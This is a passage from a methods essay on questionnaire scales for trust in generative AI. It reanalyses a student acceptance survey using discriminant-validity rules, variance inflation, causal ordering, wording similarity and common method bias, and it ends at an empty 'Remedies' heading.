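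Balázs's factors are closer to the definition of epistemic trust. Suspending critical judgment is close to accepting an answer without checking it, and epistemic authority concerns AI's standing as a source. Epistemic reliability is harder to place because, like the HAITS item on trusting information, it may overlap with functional trust.

Pandey and colleagues' factors are broader and include the user's control over the system and the influence of the setting. One of them, performance expectations, has almost the same name as performance expectancy, UTAUT's term for usefulness. If the items are as similar as the names, adding the whole scale to UTAUT would put usefulness into the model twice. A significant path from "epistemic trust" to intention would then be hard to interpret.

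The transparency items in the Chinese scale are also epistemic, but they measure the opposite attitude to Balázs's third factor. A person who insists on sources before trusting an answer should score high on demand for transparency and low on suspension of critical judgment. Two studies that each reported an effect of "epistemic" trust could therefore be reporting the effects of opposite attitudes.

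*Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Cabitza, 2026) examined whether people would let an AI system's judgement override a human one. In a survey of 610 people, those with more trust in automation were more inclined to defer to AI, particularly in high-stakes scenarios such as criminal justice and job matching. This suggests that epistemic authority and functional trust are related, but it does not show that an acceptance model would gain anything from adding a separate epistemic scale to a functional one.

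### Distrust as a separate score

The most widely used trust questionnaire in research on AI is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Its 12 items include five negative statements, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −.95 between trust and distrust and treated them as two ends of one dimension. Researchers who take this view reverse the scores on the negative items and average all 12.

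Scharowski and colleagues tested this practice with 1,485 Americans, who each watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The system worked well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted participants' answers better than a single-factor model. The comparative fit index rose from .887 to .952, and the root mean square error of approximation, for which lower is better, fell from .157 to .103, still well above the .06 standard the researchers had set. They recommend averaging the five distrust items and the seven trust items separately, without reverse-scoring any.

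They argue that a low trust score is ambiguous. It could come from a first-time user with no grounds for either trust or distrust, or from a user who has grounds for distrust after catching a chatbot inventing references. Someone who relies on a chatbot for poems but checks every citation could reasonably score high on both trust and distrust. A single average makes these people hard to tell apart.

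The experiment gives weaker support for two constructs than the fit statistics do. The failing chatbot lowered trust by 2.57 points and raised distrust by 2.50. For the car, the changes were 2.04 and 2.05. The two scores moved in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts, as they would if they measured a single dimension. All the distrust items are negatively worded, and people often answer such items differently whatever their content. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the two factors, though they consider the distinction justified by theory. An event that changed only one of the scores would be stronger evidence for two constructs.

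HAITS has a separate perceived-risk factor, but this is not independent confirmation, because four of the factor's five items are nearly identical to distrust items in the older scale. However, in the HAITS study, trust in strangers correlated with affective and competence trust but not with perceived risk. One group also combined high trust with high perceived risk, though it made up only 3.7% of the sample.

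McGrath and colleagues likewise found two factors in the 12 items but averaged them all into one score. Their short version keeps only the statements that the user feels confident in the assistant, finds it reliable and can trust it. Because it has only three items, researchers can use it several times during a task. It predicted the intention to follow an AI recommendation about as well as the full scale (.75 against .83 in one study). However, it has no items about distrust, so researchers cannot use it to distinguish wary users from new ones.

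### Using a scale in more than one country

Most of these scales have been tested in only one country. Scharowski, McGrath, De Duro and their colleagues all recruited in the United States, and so did Shang and colleagues when they developed their adjective pairs. Respondents to the Chinese scale saw the items in Chinese, and the English version is only a translation, so a researcher who uses the English wording has to validate the scale again.

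HAITS is the exception, and its results are mixed. Testing whether a scale works the same way in two countries means checking first that its items form the same factors, then that they have the same loadings. Comparing average scores also requires equal intercepts, meaning that people with the same level of trust give the same answer to an item wherever they live. HAITS met the conditions for factors and loadings, but the intercepts of some items differed between China and the United States, and the researchers had to let them vary.

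A small difference of this kind is enough to mislead. If Chinese and American respondents have equal trust but answer one item in a five-item scale a point apart, their raw averages will differ by .2. A study can use HAITS to test whether trust and intention are related in both countries, but to compare levels of trust it needs a statistical model that allows for the differing items.

The two samples also differed in ways unrelated to national culture. In the first HAITS survey, the Chinese respondents were younger on average (31 against 38), rated generative AI as far more important in their daily lives (5.58 against 2.94), and came from a different survey company. The paper reports that Chinese respondents were more concentrated in the group with high trust and low perceived risk, but these data cannot show how much of that difference is due to country.

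### Which scale suits which question

The choice depends on what the study is meant to find out.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does confidence in the system add anything to usefulness? | HAITS competence trust, without the items on speed and expected functions | The remaining items are still close to usefulness |
| Do people feel attached to a chatbot? | HAITS affective trust | Items such as "close friend" may be too strong for occasional users |
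| Do people think a chatbot is caring and responsive? | Relational items from the Chinese scale | The English wording needs its own validation |
| Does a change in a chatbot's manner affect warmth or competence? | The 27 adjective pairs | Ratings of competence tend to rise with warmth |
| Do people accept a chatbot's answers as knowledge? | Balázs's TAI-E | Check epistemic reliability for overlap with functional trust |
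| Do users actively distrust a system? | The 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, scored as two | Negative wording may create part of the difference |
| How does trust change during a task? | The three-item short version | It does not measure distrust |

TILLMI is missing from the table because its two factors are nearly inseparable. A single TILLMI score could still serve as a rough measure of how involved people are with large language models.

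None of these scales measures functional, relational and epistemic trust as three distinct factors. Researchers who need all three have to combine parts of several scales, and they cannot assume that factors from different questionnaires will remain distinct when the same people answer all of them. They should move the HAITS item on trusting information out of the competence score, pilot the combined questionnaire and run a new factor analysis before testing any path to intention.

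The instructions should also specify a task. In the Chinese interviews, one participant used AI drafts for minor work but checked specialised answers against academic sources. Another worried little about accuracy in fiction but a lot about it in AI-generated news. Most of the scales refer to AI in general, so people like these have to decide which task to think of. If usefulness items refer to coursework and trust items refer to "AI", a weak link between the two may reflect only the mismatch.

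## Testing trust and usefulness side by side: one student survey worked through

In Pitts and Motamedi's student survey, trust and usefulness overlap too much to tell from the data how much each contributes to intention on its own. Trust has no significant direct path to intention in their model, but it has a clear effect in the same data if an analyst leaves out usefulness or reports the total effect instead of the direct one.

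The survey makes a good worked example because every item, loading and correlation is published, so anyone can rerun the analysis with different choices. All eight usefulness and trust items also concern help from an AI chatbot with studying, so a mismatch between tasks cannot explain the results below.

| Scale | Item (shortened) | Mean rating, 1 to 5 | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Useful tool to have | 3.82 | .915 |
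| Usefulness | Would decrease my frustration | 3.46 | .830 |
| Usefulness | Valuable academic support when I require it | 3.63 | .882 |
| Usefulness | Would be of use to me | 3.82 | .905 |
| Trust | Could depend on it for assistance | 3.37 | .892 |
| Trust | Could rely on it for assistance | 3.45 | .917 |
| Trust | Could count on it for assistance | 3.48 | .914 |
| Trust | Could trust it for assistance | 3.28 | .874 |

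The trust items measure functional trust. None of them concerns whether the chatbot gives true answers or seems to care, so the survey doesn't measure epistemic or relational trust. One usefulness item, about support "when I require it", also partly measures dependability.

Students were more willing to call a chatbot useful than to depend on it, and they rated the statement with the word "trust" lowest of the eight. This hints that they did not read the two sets of items as identical. But a correlation doesn't depend on averages, so the two scales would still correlate perfectly if every student rated trust exactly half a point below usefulness.

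### Are the two scales distinct?

A popular rule for checking this comes from a 1981 article by Claes Fornell and David Larcker. It relies on the average variance extracted (AVE), the average share of an item's variance that its construct accounts for. With standardized loadings, AVE is the mean of the squared loadings. For usefulness:

AVE = (.915² + .830² + .882² + .905²) ÷ 4 = .78

A construct passes this test if it shares more variance with its own items than with any other construct. Researchers usually check this by comparing the square root of the construct's average variance extracted (AVE) with its correlations with other constructs. The square roots are .884 for usefulness and .900 for trust. Both are higher than the .827 correlation between the two scales, so both constructs pass.

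The heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT) gives a different answer. Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2015), in *A new criterion for assessing discriminant validity in variance-based structural equation modeling*, proposed dividing the average correlation between items from different scales by the typical correlation between items from the same scale. Working back from the published reliabilities, two usefulness items correlate at about .707 on average and two trust items at .745. A usefulness item and a trust item correlate at about .656:

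HTMT = .656 ÷ √(.707 × .745) = .904

So a usefulness item correlates with a trust item nearly as strongly as it does with another usefulness item. The ratio is .904, above both customary limits of .85 and .90. Henseler and colleagues suggest the more lenient limit for constructs that are close in meaning, with TAM as their example. The 95% interval, from recalculating the ratio on many random resamples of the students, runs from .850 to .948.

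The main reason the two rules disagree is that they use different correlations. The .827 is a correlation between scores, with no correction for unreliable measurement. The correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

.827 ÷ √(.906 × .921) = .905

Apart from rounding, this is the HTMT figure. Rönkkö and Cho (2022) prove in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* that HTMT is the same as an older error-corrected correlation. It assumes that all the items in a scale measure the construct equally well. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) relax this assumption in *HTMT2* by using geometric means, but the loadings here are similar enough that this makes little difference.

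Fornell and Larcker intended their rule for the error-corrected correlation, and Rönkkö and Cho call using the score correlation a common misuse. With the error-corrected correlation (.904) in place of the score correlation (.827), both scales fail, although trust fails by only .004.

The published AVEs are also too high because of how partial least squares works. The software builds each student's score from the items and then correlates every item with that score, so each item is partly correlated with itself. Henseler and colleagues mention an extreme case in which five items with nothing in common would each load at .45 on their own total. A factor model, which separates what the items share from the error in each, would give AVEs of roughly .71 and .74, and trust would then clearly fail.

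Henseler and colleagues generated 10,000 datasets in which six items all measured a single construct, then analysed the items as if they measured two. With partial least squares, the Fornell–Larcker rule detected the mistake in about 15% of the datasets. SmartPLS, the maker of the software used in the student survey, describes the rule as outdated in its guide *Discriminant Validity Assessment and Heterotrait-monotrait Ratio of Correlations (HTMT)*.

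Applied as its inventors intended, the rule can instead reject scales that are plainly different. Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025), in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, point out that this happens because AVE describes a single average item, while researchers use the whole scale, which is more reliable. When they reanalysed one published study, the rule rejected a pair of scales with a factor correlation of .47.

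Pieters and colleagues propose comparing the error-corrected correlation with the square root of each scale's composite reliability. Composite reliability is the share of variance in the whole scale score that is not error. The square roots are .966 for usefulness and .972 for trust, both above the correlation of .904 and the top of its interval. With the survey's more cautious reliability figures (.906 and .921), the square roots are .952 and .960, only slightly above the interval. This is a rough check, since they want the correlation to come from a well-fitting factor model.

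| Rule | Figures for trust and usefulness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fornell–Larcker with the score correlation | .827 against .884 and .900 | Distinct |
| Fornell–Larcker with the error-corrected correlation | .904 against .884 and .900 | Not distinct |
| HTMT below .85 or .90 | .904 | Not distinct |
| HTMT interval excludes 1 | .850 to .948 | Distinct |
| Square root of composite reliability | .904 against .966 and .972 | Distinct |
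| Rönkkö and Cho's four levels | Upper limit of .948 | Moderate problem |

There are so many rules that an analyst can nearly always find one that the data pass. The fixed limits rest mostly on convention. Pieters and colleagues describe an influential simulation whose designers recommended a limit of .85. The designers had decided beforehand that a true correlation of .75 was acceptable and one of .90 was not, so a limit between the two was bound to perform well.

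Comparing a single estimate with a limit also ignores sampling error. In Rönkkö and Cho's simulations with 250 respondents and a true correlation of exactly .90, the estimate fell above and below .90 about equally often. The student survey's .904 is well within sampling error of .90, and a second sample of 229 students could easily produce .89.

Rönkkö and Cho therefore advise estimating the correlation in a confirmatory factor analysis and judging it by the upper limit of its confidence interval. They see no evidence of a problem below .80, a marginal problem from .80 to .90, a moderate one from .90 to 1, and a severe one at 1 or more. A sample of this size is large enough, since with 250 respondents and three good items per scale, their estimates of a true correlation of .90 were typically off by about .03.

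If the HTMT intervals stand in for factor-analysis intervals, two of the survey's fifteen pairs of constructs have a moderate problem. These are trust and usefulness, and usefulness and intention, which has an upper limit of .911 and which Pitts and Motamedi do not flag. Usefulness and intention overlap because their items are worded alike. One usefulness item is "An AI chatbot would be of use to me while I am learning", and one intention item is "I would use an AI chatbot while I am learning". Some of the variance that usefulness explains in intention probably comes from asking nearly the same question twice.

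A moderate problem does not prove that two constructs are the same. Rönkkö and Cho note that biological sex and gender identity can correlate above .99 yet have different causes and consequences. They recommend checking whether earlier studies with the same scales found the same overlap, and explaining the high correlation before interpreting any results.

### How much do the predictors share?

Overlap between predictors makes their separate coefficients uncertain. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor (VIF). To calculate it, an analyst predicts one predictor from all the others and puts the resulting R² into this formula:

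VIF = 1 ÷ (1 − R²)

Usefulness has a VIF of 5.201, so trust, ease of use, enjoyment and social influence together account for about 81% of its variance. Trust has a VIF of 3.562, so the other four predictors account for about 72% of its variance. The margin of error around a coefficient grows with the square root of the VIF, so the margin for usefulness is about 2.3 times as wide as it would be if the predictors were unrelated.

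Pitts and Motamedi treat a VIF of 5 as the limit and report that usefulness slightly exceeds it. This cutoff is arbitrary, and an analyst who removed every predictor above it would remove usefulness, the strongest predictor here.

The overlap also affects how to read the direct path from trust to intention, which is .077 (p = .288). The usual regression formula gives a 95% interval from about −.06 to .21, so the survey is compatible with no direct effect and with one nearly as large as enjoyment's .247. Pitts and Motamedi justify their sample size with a guideline of ten people for every arrow pointing at the same construct. Five arrows point at intention, so 50 students would have met the guideline, but the interval would have been about twice as wide.

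Another statistic, f², shows what a predictor adds that no other predictor can supply:

f² = (R² with the predictor − R² without it) ÷ (1 − R² with it)

Multiplying a predictor's f² by the unexplained variance gives the drop in R² when that predictor is removed. The drop is .108 × .298 = .032, or about three percentage points, for usefulness and .010 × .298 = .003, under half a point, for trust. The unique contributions of all five predictors add up to about eight points, while the full model explains 70% of the variance in intention. The predictors explain the other 62 points jointly, and no statistic can divide that shared variance among them without further assumptions.

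The published R² and f² values seem to be averages over the resamples, which run slightly high. R² should equal the sum of each path multiplied by that predictor's correlation with intention:

.385 × .799 + .247 × .733 + .142 × .672 + .093 × .577 + .077 × .715 = .693

The published figure is .702, and the published test statistics imply f² values of .095 for usefulness and .005 for trust. The conclusions stay the same, but a reader can run this check on any study that reports its correlations.

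The p value to use for the contribution of usefulness to intention is the one for the path, which is below .001. The results table also gives a p value of .108 for the f² of usefulness, which measures the same contribution. That p value comes from dividing f² by its standard deviation, which is a poor test because f² cannot be negative.

Recalculating from the published correlations shows how much trust's apparent importance depends on the other predictors in the model.

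| Predictors of intention | Path for usefulness | Path for trust | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, ease of use (TAM) | .67 | — | 65% |
| TAM and trust | .54 | .17 | 66% |
| Ease of use, social influence, enjoyment | — | — | 64% |
| The same three and trust | — | .24 | 66% |
| The same three and usefulness | .44 | — | 69% |
| The same three, trust and usefulness | .39 | .08 | 69% |

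Trust's coefficient of .17 in the second row is significant at the 5% level by the usual regression formula. Researchers who had added only trust to TAM would have reported that it matters even after accounting for usefulness and ease of use, although it raises the explained variance by less than one percentage point. In the same data, adding enjoyment and social influence to the model reduces trust's path to .08, which is not significantly different from zero.

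Measurement error adds a further complication. Partial least squares runs its regressions on scores that still contain error, so holding the usefulness score constant does not fully hold usefulness constant. Trust can then pick up some of what the usefulness score missed. Take a model with only these two predictors. The formula used earlier for ease of use gives this path for trust when the scores are left uncorrected:

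(.715 − .799 × .827) ÷ (1 − .827²) = .17

Using the HTMT values as error-corrected correlations changes the sign:

(.761 − .858 × .904) ÷ (1 − .904²) = −.08

We can't be very confident in either number. Trust's path would be .11 if the corrected correlation between trust and usefulness were .850, the bottom of its interval, and −.52 if it were .948, the top. The correction removes a bias, but it also shows how little information the survey contains about trust apart from usefulness.

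### Direct and total effects

Pitts and Motamedi let trust influence intention through usefulness and ease of use as well as directly. The indirect effect of trust runs along three routes:

- through usefulness, .428 × .385 = .165
- through ease of use, .354 × .142 = .050
- through ease of use and then usefulness, .354 × .301 × .385 = .041

The sum is .256, and adding the direct path of .077 gives a total effect of .333. The table shows the same calculation for every predictor, alongside the plain correlations. An asterisk marks a significant direct path.

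| Predictor | Correlation with intention | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social influence | .577 | .093 | .483 | .576 |
| Enjoyment | .733 | .247* | .163 | .410 |
| Usefulness | .799 | .385* | — | .385 |
| Trust | .715 | .077 | .256 | .333 |
| Ease of use | .672 | .142 | .116 | .258 |

Usefulness and enjoyment are the only two of the five constructs that survive when judged by direct effects. Social influence has the largest total effect and usefulness the third largest, even though usefulness has the strongest correlation with intention and social influence the weakest.

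The order of the arrows produces this reversal. Social influence is the only construct with no arrow pointing at it, so its total effect is its correlation with intention, with nothing held constant. Usefulness comes last before intention, so its total effect is calculated with all the other predictors held constant, and whatever it shares with them counts toward their effects. If usefulness came first, with arrows running from it to everything else, its total effect would be .80.

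The position of trust is just as open to choice, and moving it changes its total effect a great deal.

| Position of trust | Total effect of trust on intention |
|---|---|
| After all the other predictors | .08 |
| As Pitts and Motamedi have it | .33 |
| The same, with an added arrow from trust to enjoyment | .57 |
| Before all the other predictors | .72 |

The arrow added in the third row is plausible. In the published model, trust and enjoyment are related only because social influence affects both, which implies a correlation of .580 × .559 = .32. The correlation in the students' answers is .72, so the model must be leaving out some other connection between the two. If the missing arrow ran from enjoyment to trust instead, the effect of trust would stay at .33 and the total effect of enjoyment would rise from .41 to about .60.

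The gap did not show up in the fit statistic. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) summarizes how far the correlations that a model implies are from the observed ones, and values below .08 usually count as acceptable. Pitts and Motamedi report .070, but for a saturated model, in which every construct may correlate freely with every other. This value tests whether the items fit their scales, but not the hypothesized paths between constructs. The two researchers had planned to report the SRMR for their own model too, and it would probably have been worse.

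Even a good fit would not establish which constructs influence which. Models that connect every pair of constructs reproduce the correlations equally well in any causal order. Choosing among them takes an experiment or data collected over time, but the students answered everything in one sitting.

### What an analyst can do

One option is to merge trust and usefulness into a single score, which weakens prediction very little. In a recalculation from the published correlations, the combined score has a path of .41 to intention, and the model explains about 68% of the variance instead of 69%. Merging has good precedent, since Venkatesh and his co-authors built UTAUT's usefulness construct from five older ones. *Read My Lips* (2025), which argues against adding new constructs to industrial and organizational psychology, describes research areas full of constructs that look highly similar.

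Keeping one of the old names would be a mistake, because a reader who sees a path of .41 from "trust" will take it as evidence about confidence in the chatbot, though half the items are about usefulness. Broad labels also cause problems when researchers combine studies. *A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) coded trust as a form of attitude, which it defines as students' overall evaluation of using the technology and their feelings about it. Its result for attitude therefore cannot show what trust contributed.

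Merging trust and usefulness into one score also hides events that affect only one of them. A student who catches a chatbot inventing a reference may stop relying on it for facts but still find it useful for brainstorming. The combined score would fall modestly without showing why.

Dropping one construct is simpler, and Rönkkö and Cho recommend considering it seriously when two constructs overlap in concept as well as in the data. But the path for the remaining construct then absorbs part of the dropped construct's effect. Without trust, the path for usefulness rises from .39 to .44. Without usefulness, the path for trust triples to .24 and becomes clearly significant. The analyst should choose on theoretical grounds before seeing the coefficients and name the dropped construct in the report. Otherwise readers may take the result as a finding about trust in particular.

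Rewording the items is the best option for anyone who has not yet collected data. The trust items could concern whether the chatbot works consistently or how often its explanations contain errors. The usefulness items could keep to grades, speed and understanding, without mentioning support "when I require it". Changing the scale after data collection is riskier. With HTMT at .904, deleting a single item might well bring the ratio under .90, and an analyst who tries each item in turn has a good chance of finding one that does. The new ratio would partly reflect chance, and the shorter scale might no longer cover the intended construct. Henseler and colleagues advise having at least two experts judge independently whether the remaining items still cover it. A revised scale also needs a new sample.

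Sometimes the problem is the sample rather than the items. Rönkkö and Cho describe a study of hair colour and gender that recruits only blonde men and dark-haired women. Its data could not separate the two effects, although hair colour and gender are almost unrelated in the wider population. In the student survey, 90% had used AI chatbots and 63% used them daily or weekly, and people who use a tool that often are likely to find it both useful and dependable. A researcher who wants to separate trust from usefulness should look for people in whom they differ, such as programmers who use a chatbot all day but test every line it writes.

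Analysts who keep both constructs should report direct and total effects together, because trust may work through usefulness even when its direct effect is small. Only if the model has the causal directions right and leaves out nothing important does a total effect of .33 mean that raising students' trust by one standard deviation would raise their intention by a third of one.

It helps to show the total effects for at least one other plausible order of the constructs, and to publish the full table of correlations. Rönkkö and Cho note that most such tables leave the upper half blank because it would only repeat the lower half, and they suggest printing the error-corrected correlations there. In this survey, .827 and .904 would then have appeared in the same table, on opposite sides of the diagonal.

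## Checking how much comes from wording and survey method

Some of the overlap between trust and usefulness in the student survey may come from the wording of the items, and some from each student answering every question on one form, rather than from what students think of chatbots. Researchers have estimated both effects for TAM, and both are large enough to weaken a path coefficient from a single questionnaire as evidence about users.

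### Rebuilding TAM without respondents

Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, tried to reproduce TAM from newspaper articles that had nothing to do with it. They used latent semantic analysis, which estimates how close words are in meaning from the texts in which they occur. "Doctor" and "physician" may seldom appear in the same article, but they come out close because both appear with words such as "patient" and "hospital". The procedure had six steps:

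1. They took 84,836 articles from business publications such as *Forbes* and 162,929 from general newspapers such as *The New York Times*, and analysed the two collections separately.
2. They counted how often each word occurred in each article, treating forms such as "run" and "running" as one word and giving common words less weight.
3. They reduced this table to 500 dimensions, so that 500 numbers described the position of each word.
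4. For each questionnaire item, they added up the positions of its words, ignoring word order.
5. They correlated each item's 500 numbers with those of every other item. The result looks like the correlation table from a survey, with dimensions in place of respondents.
6. They ran the analyses that Davis had run on real answers in 1989: a principal components analysis, which groups items much as a factor analysis does, and two regressions.

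In both collections, the 15 items fell into three groups that matched usefulness, ease of use and intention. Four items each fell into two groups, and Gefen and Larsen dropped them before running the regressions. The table gives the standardized paths, recalculated from the published correlations, beside those for the 229 students.

| | Business articles | General newspapers | Student survey |
|---|---|---|---|
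| Ease of use to usefulness | .72 | .59 | .75 |
| Usefulness to intention | .67 | .66 | .67 |
| Ease of use to intention | .07 | .10 | .17 |
| Variance explained in intention | 53% | 53% | 65% |

The match for usefulness is partly luck, because the students answered differently worded items. The original wording also contributed. The three intention items are a single sentence with different answer options, so they were bound to form a group. That sentence mentions using the program "on my job", and all six usefulness items also mention the job, but none of the ease-of-use items does. A method that adds up words will therefore tend to place intention closer to usefulness than to ease of use.

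### What the respondents added

Gefen and Larsen then used a 2003 survey about buying books and CDs online. Its researchers had published the correlations between all the items, so Gefen and Larsen could compare the articles with real answers to the same questions.

| | Survey answers | Business articles | General newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use to usefulness | .67 | .62 | .68 |
| Usefulness to intention | .48 | .16 | .03 |
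| Ease of use to intention | .31 | −.14 | −.09 |
| Variance explained in intention | 67% | 2% | 0% |

The articles reproduced the path from ease of use to usefulness at full strength, but barely reproduced the paths to intention. Wording may again explain the difference. Every usefulness and ease-of-use item in this survey mentions the website, while the intention items are about paying by credit card and giving the vendor information, so they share few words with the other items. Gefen and Larsen got similar results when they repeated the analysis without the words "CDs" and "books", but they left "website" in.

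They don't conclude that TAM is wrong. Journalists and survey respondents may both know that easy tools tend to be useful, in which case the articles contain real knowledge. But if researchers can reproduce a path from newspaper articles published between 1998 and 2007, they learn nothing specific to chatbots by finding it in a chatbot study. This objection applies most strongly to the path from ease of use to usefulness. It also applies to the path from usefulness to intention when the two sets of items repeat each other's words, as some do in the student survey.

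Gefen and Larsen also proposed a way to control for lexical closeness, their term for this similarity in wording. The analyst fits the model to the real answers twice, first estimating the item loadings freely and then fixing them at the values from the articles. If the second model fits clearly worse, the answers contain information that the wording alone does not. Chi-square, a measure of misfit, rose from 62.82 in the free model to 138.32 with loadings from the general newspapers, and this increase of 75.50 is far more than chance would produce.

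With loadings from the business articles, chi-square was 71.11. This is a rise of 8.29, below the 14.07 needed for significance at the 5% level. The paper prints the difference as 67.21, which is the gap between the two fixed models, and concludes that real answers fit better in both cases. With the corrected difference of 8.29, that conclusion holds only for the general newspapers. The procedure also tests only the loadings, so it cannot show how much of a path comes from wording. The side-by-side comparison of paths in the table above is more informative.

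### Trust, distrust and the limits of the argument

Gefen, Fresneda and Larsen (2020) applied latent semantic analysis to items about trust and distrust. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2021) report in *Semantic Algorithms in the Assessment of Attitudes and Personality* that the similarities between the items produced a structural model consistent with theory. The better fit of a two-factor model to survey answers is therefore weaker evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, since words such as "reliable" and "deceptive" may already belong to different groups in ordinary language.

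Jan Ketil Arnulf and his co-authors have made the general version of this argument since 2014. Their semantic theory of survey response holds that the meanings of survey items largely determine how the answers correlate. Yanitski and Westbury (2026) summarize the evidence in *semanticfa*. In three samples that answered organizational surveys, the similarity of the items' wording explained between 47% and 79% of the variance in the correlations between items, but it explained almost nothing for a personality inventory.

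Arnulf's group tentatively suggested that personality items cover many kinds of past behaviour, so the answers contain information that the wording does not. Acceptance and trust items are mostly general judgments of one system, so they are more like the items in the organizational surveys. Answers to a trust item about something the person did last week should be harder to predict from the wording than answers to "I can rely on it".

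Arnulf and Larsen found that differences between eleven ethnic samples seemed to come from how people translated and understood the survey items, not from culture. Country differences in trust could have the same cause.

Experiments are less exposed to this problem. When McGrath and colleagues compared an honest assistant with one that hid its sponsorship, average trust differed by more than two points. Both groups answered the same items, so wording alone cannot explain the difference.

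### What language models can predict

Newer tools replace word counts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent the meaning of a whole sentence. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales*, trained such a model to predict how people's answers would correlate. On new items, its predictions correlated at .59 with the observed correlations between single items and at .84 with those between whole scales. The average error for a pair of items was .17. That error is too large for judging two particular questions, but the scale predictions are accurate enough for a researcher to spot a new trust scale that will probably overlap with usefulness.

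The same methods can find duplicate scales across a whole field. Wulff and Mata trained a model on 200,000 pairs of items and used it to detect overlapping personality scales, according to *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025). In *Synthetic Construct Validity*, Sang, Larsen and Gandhi (2025) estimated from text how well items in information systems research match their constructs, and their estimates agreed with established factor loadings. *Clarifying the Conceptual Landscape in AI Literacy Measurement* places 272 items from 11 AI-literacy scales in one semantic space. These methods would also suit the trust scales for generative AI.

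Similarities in item wording are better for confirming a factor structure than for ruling one out. Yanitski and Westbury describe a comparison of several factor models of a character-strengths inventory that 31,697 people had answered. Every model that fitted the text similarities also fitted the answers, but so did about half of the models that did not. In another study, insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in the answers but not in the wording, plausibly because they occur together in the body. Survey answers are most informative where they differ from the wording like this.

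Embeddings also handle opposites badly. In Yanitski and Westbury's analysis of a personality scale, items on the same trait that people answer in opposite ways had about the same embedding similarity as items on different traits (.58 and .57). An embedding check therefore needs extra care on a scale that mixes trust and distrust items.

### One person, one form, one moment

Even unrelated scales that share no words correlate at .20 if a general liking for AI makes up a fifth of the variance in each. An analyst who uses two such scales to predict a third gets this path for each:

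(.20 − .20 × .20) ÷ (1 − .20²) = .17

In a survey of 229 people, both paths would be statistically significant. The same general liking raises a true correlation of .60 only to .68. As long as method affects all scales equally, it inflates weak correlations most and leaves their order unchanged. It therefore casts more doubt on a small significant path from trust than on the finding that usefulness correlates most strongly with intention.

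Sharma, Yetton and Crawford (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Common Method Variance*, estimated how much measurement method affects TAM results. They compared 75 data sets from 50 publications, because the effect can't be isolated within a single survey, where every answer shares the same method. All the data sets measured usefulness with agreement or similar rating scales, but they measured use in different ways.

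| How the study measured use | Example | Mean correlation with usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| System records | Time logged by the computer | .16 |
| Open-ended number | Hours of use last week | .29 |
| Labelled frequency scale | "How often do you use this system?" | .42 |
| Agreement scale | "I use the system regularly" | .59 |

How studies measured use accounted for 56% of the variance between their results. Usefulness explains about 35% of the variance in use when people rate both on agreement scales, but less than 3% when the computer records use. Sharma and colleagues also extrapolated to a study free of method effects, controlling for the type of publication, respondent and usefulness scale. They estimated a correlation of .01 between usefulness and use, which is indistinguishable from zero.

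That last estimate is too low. It is well below the .16 found in studies with system records, and it depends on assuming that all four measures capture the same thing. Logs are also flawed, since they count a program left open and miss work done elsewhere. But at most 12 of the 75 data sets used them, and the pattern held when the researchers left them out. The three remaining kinds of measure all rely on the person's own report, so faulty logs are unlikely to explain the increase from .29 to .59.

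By contrast, Davis and Venkatesh (1996), in *A critical assessment of potential measurement biases in the technology acceptance model*, found that grouping the items for each construct together, as TAM questionnaires usually do, made no significant difference to reliability, validity or the paths between constructs. Critics had suspected that people answering grouped items would simply repeat their previous answer, which would make the scales look more reliable than they are. In three experiments with 708 participants and two systems, some people saw the items grouped and others saw them mixed. Participants found the mixed version more confusing and annoying, so Davis and Venkatesh recommended keeping the items grouped.

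These experiments settle the question of item order, but they don't conflict with the findings of Sharma and colleagues. Both versions measured the constructs with the same items and had the same person answer all of them. Arnulf's theory would also predict the unchanged reliability, because items that mean the same thing should get the same answer wherever they appear.

Malhotra, Kim and Patil (2006) posed a more direct challenge, concluding that method bias in information systems research was not substantial. They relied on marker variables, a correction with its own problems, which are discussed with the remedies below. Overall, the evidence supports Sharma and colleagues' claim that method bias has a sizeable effect, but not their estimate that nothing remains once that effect is removed.

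Studies of AI tools still combine most of the survey conditions that can inflate correlations between constructs. In *AI-Automation Tooling in Computer Engineering Education* (2026), 103 students rated 12 items on six constructs in a fixed order, using the same five-point agreement scale throughout and no reversed items. The subtitle refers to evidence for a "general acceptance attitude". Such an attitude may exist, but measuring every construct the same way would also make all six scores rise and fall together.

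### Answers written by AI

Careless answers were already a problem in online surveys before chatbots. To pilot the trust scale in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, the researchers collected 200 responses through a commercial sample service and kept only 127 after checking whether people had paid attention.

Answers from a language model are harder to spot because they are coherent. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues gave several models the personality scores of 816 people and prompted them to answer nine other questionnaires as those people would. The correlations between scales in the models' answers closely resembled the human ones. The study did not look at samples contaminated with model answers, but it shows why the usual statistics are a poor defence. Coherent answers score well on reliability, factor structure and model fit, and attention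 checks catch people who don't read the questions.

The damage depends on how the false answers behave. If a tenth of the responses are random clicks with the same average and spread as the real ones, a correlation of .80 falls to .72. An AI agent that agrees with everything has the opposite effect. Take two scales that are unrelated among people, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and let a tenth of the respondents be agents that answer 5 throughout. The correlation becomes:

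(.1 × .9 × 2²) ÷ (.9 × 1² + .1 × .9 × 2²) = .29

Chatbot-written responses are an extra problem for acceptance studies, because people who have a chatbot fill in a questionnaire are probably among its heavier users. Deleting their responses removes people with high reliance from the sample, while keeping the responses means treating the chatbot's answers as evidence of how much those people trust it. Collecting answers in a supervised session avoids both problems, but the sample is smaller and more local.

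### Remedies

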